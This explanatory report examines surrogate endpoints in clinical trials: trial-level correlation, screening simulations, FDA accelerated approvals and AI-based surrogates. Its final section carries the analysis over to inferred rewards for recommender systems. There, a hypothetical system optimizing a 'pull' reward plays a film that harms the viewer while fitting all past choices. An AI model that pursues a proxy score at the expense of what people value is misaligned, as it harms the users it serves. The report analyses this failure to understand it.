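A treatment for early cancer therefore has to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7%, a hazard ratio of 0.93 or lower, before one can expect any survival benefit. This calculation assumes that the new drug's effect on the surrogate is known exactly. A real trial only estimates that effect, so Buyse and colleagues advise comparing the whole confidence interval with the threshold. A hazard ratio of 0.80 with an interval of 0.71 to 0.90 would pass, but 0.85 with an interval of 0.75 to 0.96 would not, because 0.96 is above 0.93.

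A treatment can pass the threshold and still offer too little benefit to be worth having. At a hazard ratio of exactly 0.93 for recurrence or death, the fitted line gives a hazard ratio of about 0.95 for death, and many patients might not accept months of chemotherapy for a benefit that small.

The last column of the table shows that the result for advanced cancer depends heavily on one trial of about 150 patients, which had a far larger effect than the others. *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, a set of slides by Burzykowski, gives its hazard ratios as 0.25 for progression and 0.30 for death, while no other trial had a ratio below 0.65 on either endpoint. Without this trial, the correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.74. Buyse and colleagues scrutinized the trial and found no defect that would justify leaving it out. When they kept all ten trials but used a regression method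 that limits the influence of extreme ones, the slope fell from 0.81 to 0.45. At that slope, a given effect on progression would bring only about half the survival benefit that the original slope implied.

The study nevertheless calls progression-free survival a good surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer. The evidence for early cancer is much stronger. In advanced cancer, the ten trials show that drugs which delay progression tend to prolong life, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

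### How high must the correlation be?

The German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefit of drugs, judges surrogates by the 95% confidence interval for the trial-level correlation. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026), a review of prostate cancer trials, gives the cut-offs. IQWiG regards a surrogate as highly reliable if the interval's lower limit is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and as invalid if the upper limit is at most 0.70 (an R² of 0.49). Many surrogates will meet neither condition.

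Because the rule uses confidence limits, a high correlation from a few trials isn't enough. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.95 needs about 15 trials before its lower limit reaches 0.85. A correlation of 0.90 needs about 86, and few diseases have that many comparable trials that recorded both endpoints.

Both colorectal surrogates count as highly reliable on the published intervals. But those intervals extend above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the method behind them is only a rough guide near that limit. The standard approximation, which never exceeds 1, gives an interval of about 0.76 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.94 in ten trials, so disease-free survival would miss the cut-off. Progression-free survival would still pass with all ten trials, but would fail if the trial of 150 patients were left out. A surrogate's official status can therefore depend on how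 a statistician calculates an interval or on whether one small trial took place.

### Errors in the estimated effects

The graph of trials can also mislead because the two estimated effects behind each point contain chance errors that tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that in a cancer screening trial, the screened group happens to include more people with aggressive tumors. That group will have more late-stage cancers and more deaths, even if screening does nothing. In another trial, the imbalance will go the other way. Such trials plotted together form a rising line that has nothing to do with screening.

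Burzykowski gives a formula for the size of this distortion. Let R be the true correlation between the effects and ρ the correlation between the errors in their estimates. Let κ be the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true effects, with one value for the surrogate (κS) and one for the true endpoint (κT). The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is roughly

R / √((1 + κS)(1 + κT)) + ρ / √((1 + 1/κS)(1 + 1/κT)).

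If the errors vary as much as the true effects, both κ values are 1, and the observed correlation is halfway between R and ρ. With ρ = 0.66, a perfect surrogate would have an observed correlation of 0.83, and a useless one would have 0.33. If the trials are large enough to bring both κ values down to 0.1, these figures become 0.97 and 0.06. Even large trials may not achieve this when deaths are rare, because they then estimate the effect on deaths imprecisely.

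Two groups published simulations of this problem in 2026. Both were prompted by a dispute over whether late-stage cancers can stand in for deaths in screening trials, the question Prentice had examined for breast cancer. Reviews that correlated screening's effects on late-stage cancers and on deaths across past trials had reached very different conclusions.

*Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) simulated sets of ten trials with 20,000 people in each group. In the unscreened groups, 2% of people had a late-stage cancer, which killed 75% of them, and 1% had an early-stage cancer, which killed 10%. In one simulation, screening had no effect on either late-stage cancers or deaths, so the trials contained no information about how the two effects are related. An ordinary regression still gave a statistically significant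 slope in 94 of 100 repetitions. In another simulation, screening reduced late-stage cancers by 12.5% in every trial without preventing any deaths, and the regression gave a significant slope in 86% of repetitions.

These two cases are extreme because the true effects did not vary between trials. Long and colleagues also combined trials whose true effects varied, but with no relationship between the effect on the surrogate and the effect on the final outcome. The average slope was then 0.46 instead of zero, and 17% of repetitions gave a significant result, compared with the 5% that a sound test would allow. With 100,000 people per group, the slope fell to 0.12 and the share of significant results to 7%. Weighting trials by size would not have removed the bias, because all the trials in a simulation were the same size. Long and colleagues also proved that the errors are positively correlated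 whenever late-stage cancers are deadlier than early-stage ones in both groups, which is true of nearly any cancer worth screening for.

They then reexamined a review by Feng and colleagues, which had found a correlation of 0.99 across four ovarian cancer screening trials, with an interval of 0.51 to 1.00. The data from two of the trials were compatible with no effect on either endpoint, and the data from a third were compatible with no effect on deaths. The fourth trial had only 27 cancer deaths in total. The high correlation could therefore be due to chance.

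In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) used simulated trials, modeled on real trials for six cancers, to test how well the correlation separates good surrogates from bad ones. When the surrogate was valid, screening caught some cancers earlier and those patients did as well as anyone else with an early-stage cancer, so the earlier stage accounted for the entire benefit. When it was invalid, screening also caught some cancers earlier, but those patients were as likely to die as if their cancers had reached a late stage.

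The average correlation was 0.61 for the valid surrogate and 0.41 for the invalid one, but the figures for single cancers overlapped. With rates typical of lung cancer, the invalid surrogate had a correlation of 0.67, higher than the valid surrogate's 0.58 for breast cancer. For liver cancer, the two were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.58. The valid surrogate's average of 0.61 is below even the lower of IQWiG's cut-offs, so with enough trials of this kind, the rule would reject it even though it carries the whole benefit of screening.

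In the same simulations, when screening worked and the surrogate was valid, a trial had a 76% chance of finding a significant reduction in late-stage cancers but only a 37% chance of finding one in deaths. A trial that finds only the reduction in late-stage cancers therefore doesn't refute the surrogate, though such results are commonly used to dismiss one. The trial may have been too small to detect a reduction in deaths.

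The fitted line was more informative than the correlation. Sasieni and colleagues used it to estimate the effect on deaths of screening that reduces late-stage cancers by 15%. For valid surrogates, the upper confidence limit for the relative risk of death averaged 0.93, which points to a real benefit. For invalid ones it averaged 1.03, so no benefit could be claimed. This is compatible with the false slopes that Long and colleagues found, because a regression line always passes through the average of its points. If screening reduces late-stage cancers by 12.5% on average and prevents no deaths, the line may be steep but will still predict a benefit close to zero at 12.5%, which the slope or correlation alone would not show.

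Sasieni and colleagues consider the correlation unreliable and would judge screening surrogates by causal reasoning instead. Long and colleagues would keep the regression, provided that the model accounts for the errors in each trial's estimates, and they name the method of the 2000 paper as one that does. The simulations support Long and colleagues here, because Sasieni and colleagues tested only simple correlations and fitted lines, with and without weights. In the advanced colorectal trials, accounting for the errors made little difference, raising the trial-level R² from 0.93 to 0.98, according to Burzykowski.

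For screening, however, the better models may be impractical. They require the correlation between the errors in each trial, and published reports rarely give the death rates by stage needed to calculate it. Long and colleagues had only one estimate, 0.66 from a large lung cancer trial, and had to try a range of values for the other trials. The better models also require many trials whose true effects differ. When Buyse and colleagues simulated small trials with little real variation between them, their software produced an answer in 98% of runs with 50 trials but in only 44% with 10.

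### Applying the result to a new treatment

Even a perfect analysis of past trials describes only the treatments tested in them. Sasieni and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly surrogate, the share of invited people who attend screening. If screening prevents deaths among those who attend, trials with higher attendance will prevent more deaths, and the correlation across similar trials will be excellent. But a new trial could have excellent attendance and clinics so overwhelmed that patients with a positive test wait months for a diagnosis. By then they would have symptoms, and screening would have prevented no deaths. Attendance predicted the benefit in earlier trials only because their clinics acted promptly on the results.

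New kinds of drugs raise the same problem. The colorectal trials tested conventional chemotherapy, but by 2008 doctors had begun to use antibodies such as bevacizumab and cetuximab, which work differently. Buyse and colleagues warned that the threshold they had calculated might not hold for these drugs. They suggest including several types of treatment in the analysis from the start. If drugs that work in different ways all fall on the same line, a new type is more likely to fall on it too. They admit that this is a very demanding standard. The 2000 paper calls the assumption that a new treatment will follow the old relationship a "leap of faith", to be justified mainly by biology.

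Sasieni and colleagues add that this method comes too late for a new type of screening, because by the time there are enough trials to analyze together, those trials will have shown whether screening saves lives. They propose a series of cheaper checks for what could go wrong. Before a trial begins, for example, cancer registries can show whether early-stage patients survive more often and whether most deaths come from cancers found late. Researchers can then apply the new test to patients at diagnosis and follow them to find out whether it mainly detects cancers that are deadly at any stage. Unlike a correlation, these checks directly address the cause of a possible failure. All three authors work on trials that use advanced stage as an endpoint, and Sasieni is a paid adviser to GRAIL, a company that sells a cancer screening test, so they have an interest in the surrogate's acceptance. Others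 can check the simulations independently of that interest, but the authors acknowledge that the pass marks they suggest for each check are arbitrary.

Baker (2017), in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*, combines the statistics of past trials with judgments about the new one. He fits a line through the past effects but forces it through zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no expected effect on the outcome. This also makes the result independent of which treatment researchers label as the control, which matters when trials compare one active drug with another. The drawback is that a harm common to all the drugs, which would normally show up as a line that misses zero, can distort the slope instead. Baker's criteria for using a surrogate in a new trial are:

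- The trial must not need too many extra patients. Predicting the effect on the true endpoint is less precise than measuring it, so a trial that relies on the surrogate needs more people for the same precision, and investigators must decide whether the time saved is worth it.
- The predictions must differ enough to be useful. The gap between the highest and lowest predicted effects in the past trials, divided by the width of the prediction limits at a typical effect, should be more than 1.
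- The new treatment must work by a similar biological mechanism to the old ones.
- Patients must receive similar care after the surrogate is measured. If doctors have a new drug for patients whose cancer progresses, for instance, delaying progression may no longer prolong life by as much as before.
- The new treatment must carry little risk of serious side effects that appear after the surrogate is measured.

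With the ordinary fitted lines used earlier, the ratio in the second criterion is about 1.1 for drug family A and 0.02 for family B. Family A would barely pass. The ratio doesn't help with the last three criteria, which depend on knowledge of the disease and the drug. Torcetrapib would have failed the third criterion because it did not work the way statins do. The last criterion is the hardest to apply because investigators must estimate the risk of later side effects from what they already know about the drug.

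## How do regulators accept surrogates, and how often do these hold up?

US law recognizes two kinds of surrogate endpoint. A surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit" can support a traditional approval, while one only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support an accelerated approval, which requires the company to check the benefit afterwards. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists both kinds. For example, lower blood pressure can support traditional approval of a drug for hypertension, but clearing amyloid from the brain can support only accelerated approval of an Alzheimer's drug.

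### Accelerated approval

Robert Temple, an FDA official, drew this distinction in the 1980s. It became the basis of accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the HIV epidemic, according to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), in which the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues for better surrogates. Accelerated approval is for serious or life-threatening diseases. The company may sell its drug at once but must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails to confirm the benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

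A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval. It also made companies report their progress every six months and simplified the withdrawal procedure. The FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on what counts as "under way". In another draft that August, it asked companies running randomized cancer trials to check survival for signs of harm even when the main endpoint is a surrogate.

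It is less clear how much evidence makes a surrogate "known" to predict benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo that calls for stricter review, notes that FDA officials used to describe a meta-analysis of trials as the usual minimum for traditional approval. More recently they have described a wider range of evidence, including epidemiological data and studies of how the disease works.

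### The public table

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required the FDA to publish the surrogates it had accepted, and the first table appeared in 2018. The FDA must update the table every six months, and it now has more than 200 entries. Each entry gives the disease, the patients, the surrogate, the type of approval and how the drug works. The FDA warns companies not to assume that a listed surrogate is acceptable for their own drug. It decides case by case, considering the patients, the drug's mechanism and the other treatments available.

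Some entries reflect this caution. The FDA accepts bone density as the main endpoint for osteoporosis drugs in men, but only after the drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Sodium fluoride, which made bone denser without preventing spinal fractures, would not have qualified. By contrast, the FDA calls the blood pressure surrogate "mechanism agnostic", meaning it is not tied to one way of lowering the pressure.

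The table has no column for the strength of the evidence or for the outcome each surrogate is meant to predict. The second omission matters for glycated hemoglobin, which the FDA accepts for traditional approval of diabetes drugs. Fleming and Powers consider it a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, but in the ACCORD trial, lowering it intensively was followed by more deaths. A reader cannot tell from the table which of these outcomes the FDA expects it to predict.

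The FDA says its table of surrogates leaves out those whose confirmatory trials failed. Yet the table includes birth before 37 weeks as a surrogate for progesterone-like drugs, although in 2023 the FDA withdrew Makena, a drug it had approved on that basis. Makena's failure does not discredit the surrogate, because the drug improved neither the rate of early births nor the clinical outcome in its confirmatory trial. The table does not show whether a failed confirmatory trial was evidence against the drug or against the surrogate.

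A second program lets researchers get a surrogate approved for general use in a particular kind of trial. It requires evidence from several randomized trials that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true endpoint. The first major success was bone density, which qualified for use in osteoporosis trials on December 19, 2025. The project had begun in 2013, and most of the necessary data already existed.

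### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab (brand name Avastin) is an antibody that blocks a protein tumors use to grow blood vessels. The FDA had already approved it for colorectal cancer when Miller and colleagues reported the E2100 trial in 2007. The trial randomly assigned 722 patients with metastatic breast cancer to receive the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, alone or with bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 months without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

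FDA advisers voted 5 to 4 against approving bevacizumab in December 2007, but the agency granted it accelerated approval in February 2008. Two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, tested it with different chemotherapy drugs. The drug delayed progression by only about one to three months, and patients did not live longer.

In July 2010, FDA advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove bevacizumab's breast cancer indication. The FDA proposed removing it that December, but the manufacturer, Genentech, appealed. After a public hearing in June 2011, a panel unanimously supported withdrawal, and FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval on November 18, 2011. She cited the lack of proof that patients lived longer or better, and risks including severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or intestines. The drug remained on the market for other cancers.

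A pooled analysis of all three trials (2,447 patients) found a median survival of 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 26.4 months without it. The drug did not shorten life on average, so this was not a case of the surrogate paradox. The confirmatory trials found a smaller effect on progression than E2100 had, and that effect was not accompanied by longer survival. Revocation came three years and nine months after approval, even though the confirmatory trials had finished quickly.

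The FDA still accepts progression-free survival for breast cancer drugs, under either type of approval, depending on factors such as the size and duration of the effect. The Institute for Progress sees little evidence for this surrogate in breast cancer but calls it highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer. The colorectal evidence is weaker than that suggests because it depends heavily on one small trial.

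### How many approvals are confirmed?

*Cancer drugs approved on the basis of a surrogate end point and subsequent overall survival* (Kim and Prasad, 2015) examined the FDA's 54 cancer drug approvals from 2008 through 2012, of which 36 relied on a surrogate. After a median of 4.4 years, randomized trials had shown longer survival for 5 of the 36 (the 14% cited by van de Weerdt and colleagues) and no gain for 18. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 13.

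The 14% figure is 5 out of 36 approvals, which counts those with unknown results as failures. Among the 23 approvals with known results, the share is 22%. That is still low, though a drug may also be worth having because it improves how patients feel. The count includes both traditional and accelerated approvals, so it doesn't measure how well the confirmatory-trial system works.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined the accelerated approval system for cancer drugs in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025) followed approvals for digestive system cancers up to January 2025 in *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*.

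| Accelerated approvals counted | Total | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, granted 2013–2017 (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff) | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |
| Digestive cancers, granted 2006 to January 2025 (Jamal and colleagues) | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 (20%) | 10 (67%) |

The first row better shows what eventually happens, because every approval in it had at least five years of follow-up. Fourteen of the 15 approvals in the second row date from 2015 or later, and some were too recent for a confirmatory trial to have finished.

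A drug can be converted to full approval without evidence that it helps patients live longer or better. Of the 46 approvals in the first row, 29 were converted, but only 20 (43%) had such evidence from a confirmatory trial. When the FDA first approved a drug because it shrank tumors, it often accepts progression-free survival, another surrogate, as confirmation.

The three withdrawals in the second row happened for different reasons. Nivolumab had shrunk tumors in 14.3% of patients with liver cancer but failed in a later trial against an older drug, sorafenib. Pembrolizumab failed in two later trials in stomach cancer. The maker of infigratinib, a drug for bile duct cancer, withdrew it because too few patients enrolled in the confirmatory trial to show whether the drug worked.

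Jamal and colleagues also examined the 67 trials behind all 60 digestive cancer approvals of the period. Of the 28 trials with a surrogate as the main endpoint, 7 showed a statistically significant survival gain. Twelve of the 67 trials had no comparison group, so they could not have shown a survival gain. If all 12 were among the 28, as seems likely, then 7 of the 16 surrogate trials with a comparison group showed a gain. Quality of life improved in 5 of the 21 surrogate trials that measured it.

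The 39 trials with survival as a main endpoint did not find large benefits either, with a median gain of 2.1 months. People can therefore blame a surrogate for a small benefit that would have been just as small if the trial had measured survival.

Other reviews assess the surrogates themselves. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 FDA studies of cancer surrogates, in which only one of the studies found a strong correlation with overall survival. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) estimates that 23% of cancer surrogates reach a trial-level R² of 0.85. That cut-off is higher than IQWiG's, but IQWiG applies its own to the lower confidence limit.

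Outside cancer, the evidence is often missing. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Of the other 15, only 3 showed consistently strong associations. Some of the 22 may still be good surrogates.

### HIV, blood pressure and LDL cholesterol

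The drugs that made HIV treatable reached patients through accelerated approval. In March 1996 the FDA approved one of them, indinavir, which blocks an enzyme the virus needs to make working copies of itself, because it reduced the amount of virus in the blood and raised CD4 counts. In 1997 Hammer and colleagues reported ACTG 320, a trial that compared two older drugs with and without indinavir in 1,156 patients. AIDS or death occurred in 6% of patients given indinavir and 11% of those not given it, while 1.4% of the first group and 3.1% of the second died.

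The investigators had this result when they stopped the trial in February 1997, about eleven months after patients could first get indinavir. Earlier access was a substantial gain for people with advanced AIDS, many of whom would not have survived the wait. US deaths from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, mainly because of drug combinations like this one.

The FDA and outside researchers then combined data on more than 5,000 patients from antiviral trials. Patients whose viral load fell further and stayed low were less likely to develop AIDS or die. This individual-level association would not be enough on its own to validate viral load as a surrogate, but randomized trials such as ACTG 320 showed the same pattern between treatments. There was also a strong biological reason to expect it, since HIV causes AIDS and the drugs work by suppressing HIV.

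The CD4 count was less reliable. In ESPRIT, a trial of 4,111 patients, interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts substantially but did not prevent AIDS or death. The FDA now bases traditional approval of HIV treatments on the viral load. The goal for most patients is an undetectable level, but for those who have already tried many drugs, a reduction of more than about 68% (0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale) is enough.

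Blood pressure has the longest record as a surrogate. In a US Veterans Administration trial of 143 men with very high blood pressure, reported in 1967, serious complications occurred in 27 of the men on placebo and 2 of those on treatment. Later trials, including SHEP, found the same benefit in milder cases. Because this benefit holds for many kinds of drug, companies can test a new one in a few hundred people over a few months, as AstraZeneca did with baxdrostat.

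Even so, two drugs that lower blood pressure by similar amounts can have different effects on the heart. The large ALLHAT trial compared doxazosin with chlorthalidone, the diuretic used in SHEP. Systolic pressure differed by only 2 or 3 mm Hg between the groups, but about twice as many patients on doxazosin developed heart failure, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial in 2000. Fleming and Powers found that blood pressure is a poor predictor of heart failure in particular.

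The FDA took a greater risk with LDL cholesterol. In 1987 it approved lovastatin, the first statin, because the drug lowered LDL. The best trial evidence at the time came from cholestyramine, which works in a different way. Proof that a statin saves lives came in 1994 from the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, which followed 4,444 patients with heart disease for a median of 5.4 years. Simvastatin lowered LDL by 35%, and 8% of the patients taking it died, compared with 12% on placebo.

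The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration later pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 people. For each reduction of 1 millimole per liter in LDL (about 39 mg/dL), major vascular events such as heart attacks and strokes fell by about 22%, and deaths by about 10%. Patients therefore had access to an effective class of drugs for seven years before the survival benefit was proven. Nobody could have been sure of that benefit in 1987, and a later drug, torcetrapib, lowered LDL but increased deaths.

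### Faster approval or better evidence?

Supporters of surrogates argue that long trials keep companies from developing some drugs. A company usually files its patent before the trials begin, so each extra year of testing leaves it one less year to sell the drug without competition. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where 92% of approvals used short-term surrogates, with solid tumors, where 53% did. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

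These figures support the claim that companies respond to shorter trials, although blood cancers and solid tumors also differ in other ways. They do not show that the extra investment produces drugs that help patients. Van de Weerdt and colleagues also question how much time surrogates save, citing an analysis of cancer trials that found a relatively small saving. The saving is likely to be smallest where patients die soon after their disease progresses, as Buyse and colleagues found in ovarian cancer.

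Critics point to approvals the FDA granted against the advice of its own experts. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, after a small trial found a slight increase in dystrophin, the protein patients lack. According to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA then approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate, and at the time of the memo no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of them.

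In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's antibody aducanumab because it clears amyloid from the brain. The agency's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the main trials. Three advisers resigned in protest, Medicare restricted coverage, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug. But another antibody that clears amyloid, lecanemab, slowed cognitive decline by 27% over 18 months in a trial of about 1,800 people, though the absolute benefit was small, at less than half a point on an 18-point scale. Amyloid may therefore be a usable surrogate for some antibodies, but the FDA did not have the evidence to know that in 2021.

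The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The Institute for Progress also thinks aducanumab's approval was a mistake, and it complains that the FDA makes new surrogates pass a demanding test but rarely checks old ones. It wants public investment in validation and a faster route for good surrogates. The Federation of American Scientists wants the FDA to publish the evidence for every surrogate, review the list each year and drop those that fail. Both proposals need someone to pay for the research. Companies have little incentive to do so, because a validated surrogate also helps their competitors, and they could lose an approved drug if a surrogate is discredited.

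It is harder to agree on what to do before that evidence exists. Early approval of new HIV drugs made sense in 1996 because patients faced early death without them, and a trial already under way would soon reveal any mistake. Patients who might benefit from eteplirsen also had few alternatives, but years passed without an answer about whether it worked. The record of confirmatory trials suggests that the speed and quality of the follow-up trial matter as much as the initial choice of surrogate.

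### AI predictions as surrogates

Some researchers now propose using an AI model's prediction of a patient's outcome as the surrogate. For example, a model might estimate the risk of heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. If a drug lowered the predicted risk within months, investigators might not have to wait years to see who developed heart failure.

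The FDA has accepted an AI tool called AIM-MASH for use in trials. It scores liver biopsies from patients with a form of fatty liver disease, a job pathologists normally do. The biopsy findings were already an accepted surrogate, so the main question is whether the tool scores them correctly. Predicting heart failure from an ECG is different because the prediction is itself a new surrogate.

*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* proposes a way to use such predictions without a comparison group. Researchers train a model on untreated patients with known outcomes, then give it ECGs that other patients had before and after treatment. If the two ECGs are two years apart, the model predicts the risk seven years after the first and five years after the second, so both predictions refer to the same date. The average difference between the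 two predictions is the estimated treatment effect.

This works only if treated and untreated patients with the same ECG have the same risk of heart failure, which is essentially Prentice's main condition. A drug that damages the heart in a way the ECG does not show would violate it. Researchers cannot test the condition without outcome data from treated patients, however accurate the model is in untreated patients.

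A simulation in the paper shows that accuracy can reveal little. Two hidden traits contribute equally to a patient's outcome, and treatment changes only the first. The model receives a measurement of each trait, either exact or noisy. The paper's formulas give a true treatment effect of about 0.66.

| Measurement of the trait that treatment changes | Measurement of the other trait | Model's R² for patients' outcomes | Average error in the treatment effect |
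|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Very noisy | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Very noisy | Exact | 0.51 | −0.53 |
| Exact | Slightly noisy | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| Slightly noisy | Exact | 0.81 | −0.22 |

The first two models predict outcomes about equally well, but one recovers nearly the whole treatment effect and the other misses about 80% of it. The last model is far more accurate than the first but still misses a third of the effect. A model can use either trait to predict who will fall ill, but to estimate the treatment's effect, it needs a measure of the trait that the treatment changes.

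The paper also offers a correction for when researchers know the true outcomes of some treated patients:

corrected effect = average predicted change + average error in treated patients − average error in untreated patients,

where the error is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. In the simulation, knowing the outcomes of 5% of patients was enough to remove nearly all the bias, even for the second model in the table. But that model then added only modest precision. The 95% confidence interval was 0.63 wide, compared with 0.89 when the researchers ignored the model and used only the known outcomes. With exact measurements of both traits, the width fell to 0.10.

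The researchers then tried the method on two breast cancer treatments known to increase the risk of heart failure, anthracyclines (644 patients) and trastuzumab (195 patients). Their ECG model ranked a patient who developed heart failure as higher risk than one who did not about 85% of the time. Without the correction, it estimated the effect of anthracyclines better than that of trastuzumab. This may be because anthracyclines cause lasting structural damage, while trastuzumab is thought to act through a different, reversible mechanism.

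After researchers corrected the estimates for both treatments using the true outcomes of half the patients, the estimates were consistent with those from a conventional comparison with other breast cancer patients. That comparison was not randomized, so it could also be wrong. The correction was possible because doctors have used both treatments for decades. For a new drug, researchers would have to follow at least some treated patients until their outcomes were known, losing some of the time the surrogate was meant to save.

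## Does behavioral fit meet the standard set for surrogates?

Behavioral fit does not generally meet the standard set for surrogates. An ECG model can predict heart failure accurately and still mispredict a drug's effect. In the same way, an inferred reward can predict every choice a person makes and still lead a system to harm that person. Prentice's conditions help identify what goes wrong, but applying them to behavior requires deciding what corresponds to the treatment, and there are two reasonable answers.

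### What counts as the treatment?

A researcher choosing between two inferred rewards usually keeps the one that predicts behavior better. In the medical analogy, replacing one reward with the other is the treatment. The researcher takes the improvement in behavioral fit as a sign that a system trained on the new reward will serve people better.

A developer who already has an inferred reward faces a different decision, such as whether to let the system play a new kind of film. Here the treatment is the change in what the system does. The developer takes a rise in the system's score on the inferred reward as a sign that people are better off.

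| | Medicine | Reading 1: a new reward | Reading 2: a change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A drug in place of a placebo | One inferred reward in place of another | A change in what the system does |
| Effect on the surrogate | Change in blood pressure | Change in behavioral fit | Change in the score on the inferred reward |
| Effect on the true endpoint | Change in strokes | Change in how well the resulting system serves what people value | Change in value to the person |
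| Surrogate effect in the film example below | | 0 | +7 |
| True effect in the film example below | | −8 | −8 |

A reward's accuracy on held-out choices measures how well it predicts choices, not whether its score is a good surrogate for judging changes to the system. These are easy to confuse. A team whose reward predicts 95% of held-out choices might wrongly conclude that any system with a high score on that reward must be good for its users.

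### A film with pull 10 and worth −5

Suppose every film in a catalog has two unobserved scores. Pull is how strongly the film attracts a viewer, and worth is how much good it does the viewer, by the viewer's own standards. In every film so far, the two scores are equal, at 1, 2 or 3. The viewer chooses from many menus and always takes the film with the highest score. An inferred reward equal to pull and another equal to worth both predict every choice, including the held-out ones.

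The service then starts choosing films for the viewer and adds a new title with pull 10 and worth −5, perhaps a series full of cliffhangers that keeps the viewer up all night. A system trained on pull plays the new title, while a system trained on worth plays a film with worth 3.

In reading 1, replacing the worth reward with the pull reward leaves the fit at 100% but lowers the viewer's benefit from 3 to −5. Prentice's main condition is that once we know the surrogate, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the true endpoint. The condition fails here because both systems have the same fit, yet the viewer's benefit depends entirely on which reward the system uses. It failed in the same way for Drug C, which saved lives without affecting recurrence.

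Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the true endpoint. Fit carries none when it is the same for both rewards, although it can still rule out bad ones. With only the old films, a reward that ranks them backwards would predict none of the choices, and a system using it would play films worth 1. Once the new film arrives, poor fit no longer reliably identifies a bad reward. A reward that favors the film with the least pull still predicts none of the choices, but a system using it gives the viewer 1, while one using the pull reward gives −5.

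A small change to the example produces the surrogate paradox. Suppose that in one menu out of 100 the viewer chose a film with pull 3 and worth 2 over one with pull 2 and worth 3. The pull reward now predicts 100% of the choices and the worth reward 99%. A researcher who selects by fit will pick the pull reward for one percentage point of accuracy, and the viewer will lose 8 in worth whenever the new film is available. Selecting by fit picks the reward that matches what drives the choices, which may not be what the viewer values.

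In reading 2, the developer has the pull reward and is deciding whether to play the new film. The score rises from 3 to 10, while the worth falls from 3 to −5. With the worth reward, the score would have fallen too, but the old choices don't show which reward to use.

For a single film, this case technically satisfies Prentice's definition, which requires only that the treatment affect the surrogate if and only if it affects the true endpoint. Here it affects both, in opposite directions. The main condition visibly fails when we add up several evenings. A viewer who watches six old films rated 3 and one rated 2 has a total score of 20 and a worth of 20. A viewer who watches the new film twice also has a total score of 20, but a worth of −10. The outcome therefore depends on whether the developer made the change, even when the score is the same.

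VanderWeele's *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013) describes three routes to a reversal. The first is harm that bypasses the surrogate, which happens with the new film because the pull doesn't reflect a lost night's sleep. The second, a common cause, probably plays a part as well. Good writing may have given the old films both their pull and their worth, in which case adding pull by other means brings no benefit. That would explain why the 7 extra points did the viewer no good, but the harm itself comes by the first route. The third, benefit and harm in different people, doesn't apply because the example has only one viewer. In reading 1 the harm also bypasses the surrogate, because the choice of reward determines how the system treats the new film without affecting the fit to old choices.

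### Why held-out choices from the same menus do not help

Researchers hold out data to find out whether a model has merely memorized the choices used to fit it. Neither film reward has done that. They agree on every film in the old menus, so they agree on every menu anyone can make from those films. Bayes' rule shows what happens as choices accumulate:

new odds of pull against worth = old odds × (probability of the choices under pull / probability of the choices under worth).

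The fraction is always 1, so a million more choices do not change the odds. A blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, makes the same point about any two theories with identical predictions, and adds that their relative probability is irrelevant in practice, since either can be used to make predictions. That is true of the film rewards while the service only predicts choices, but it matters a great deal which reward is right once the service selects films.

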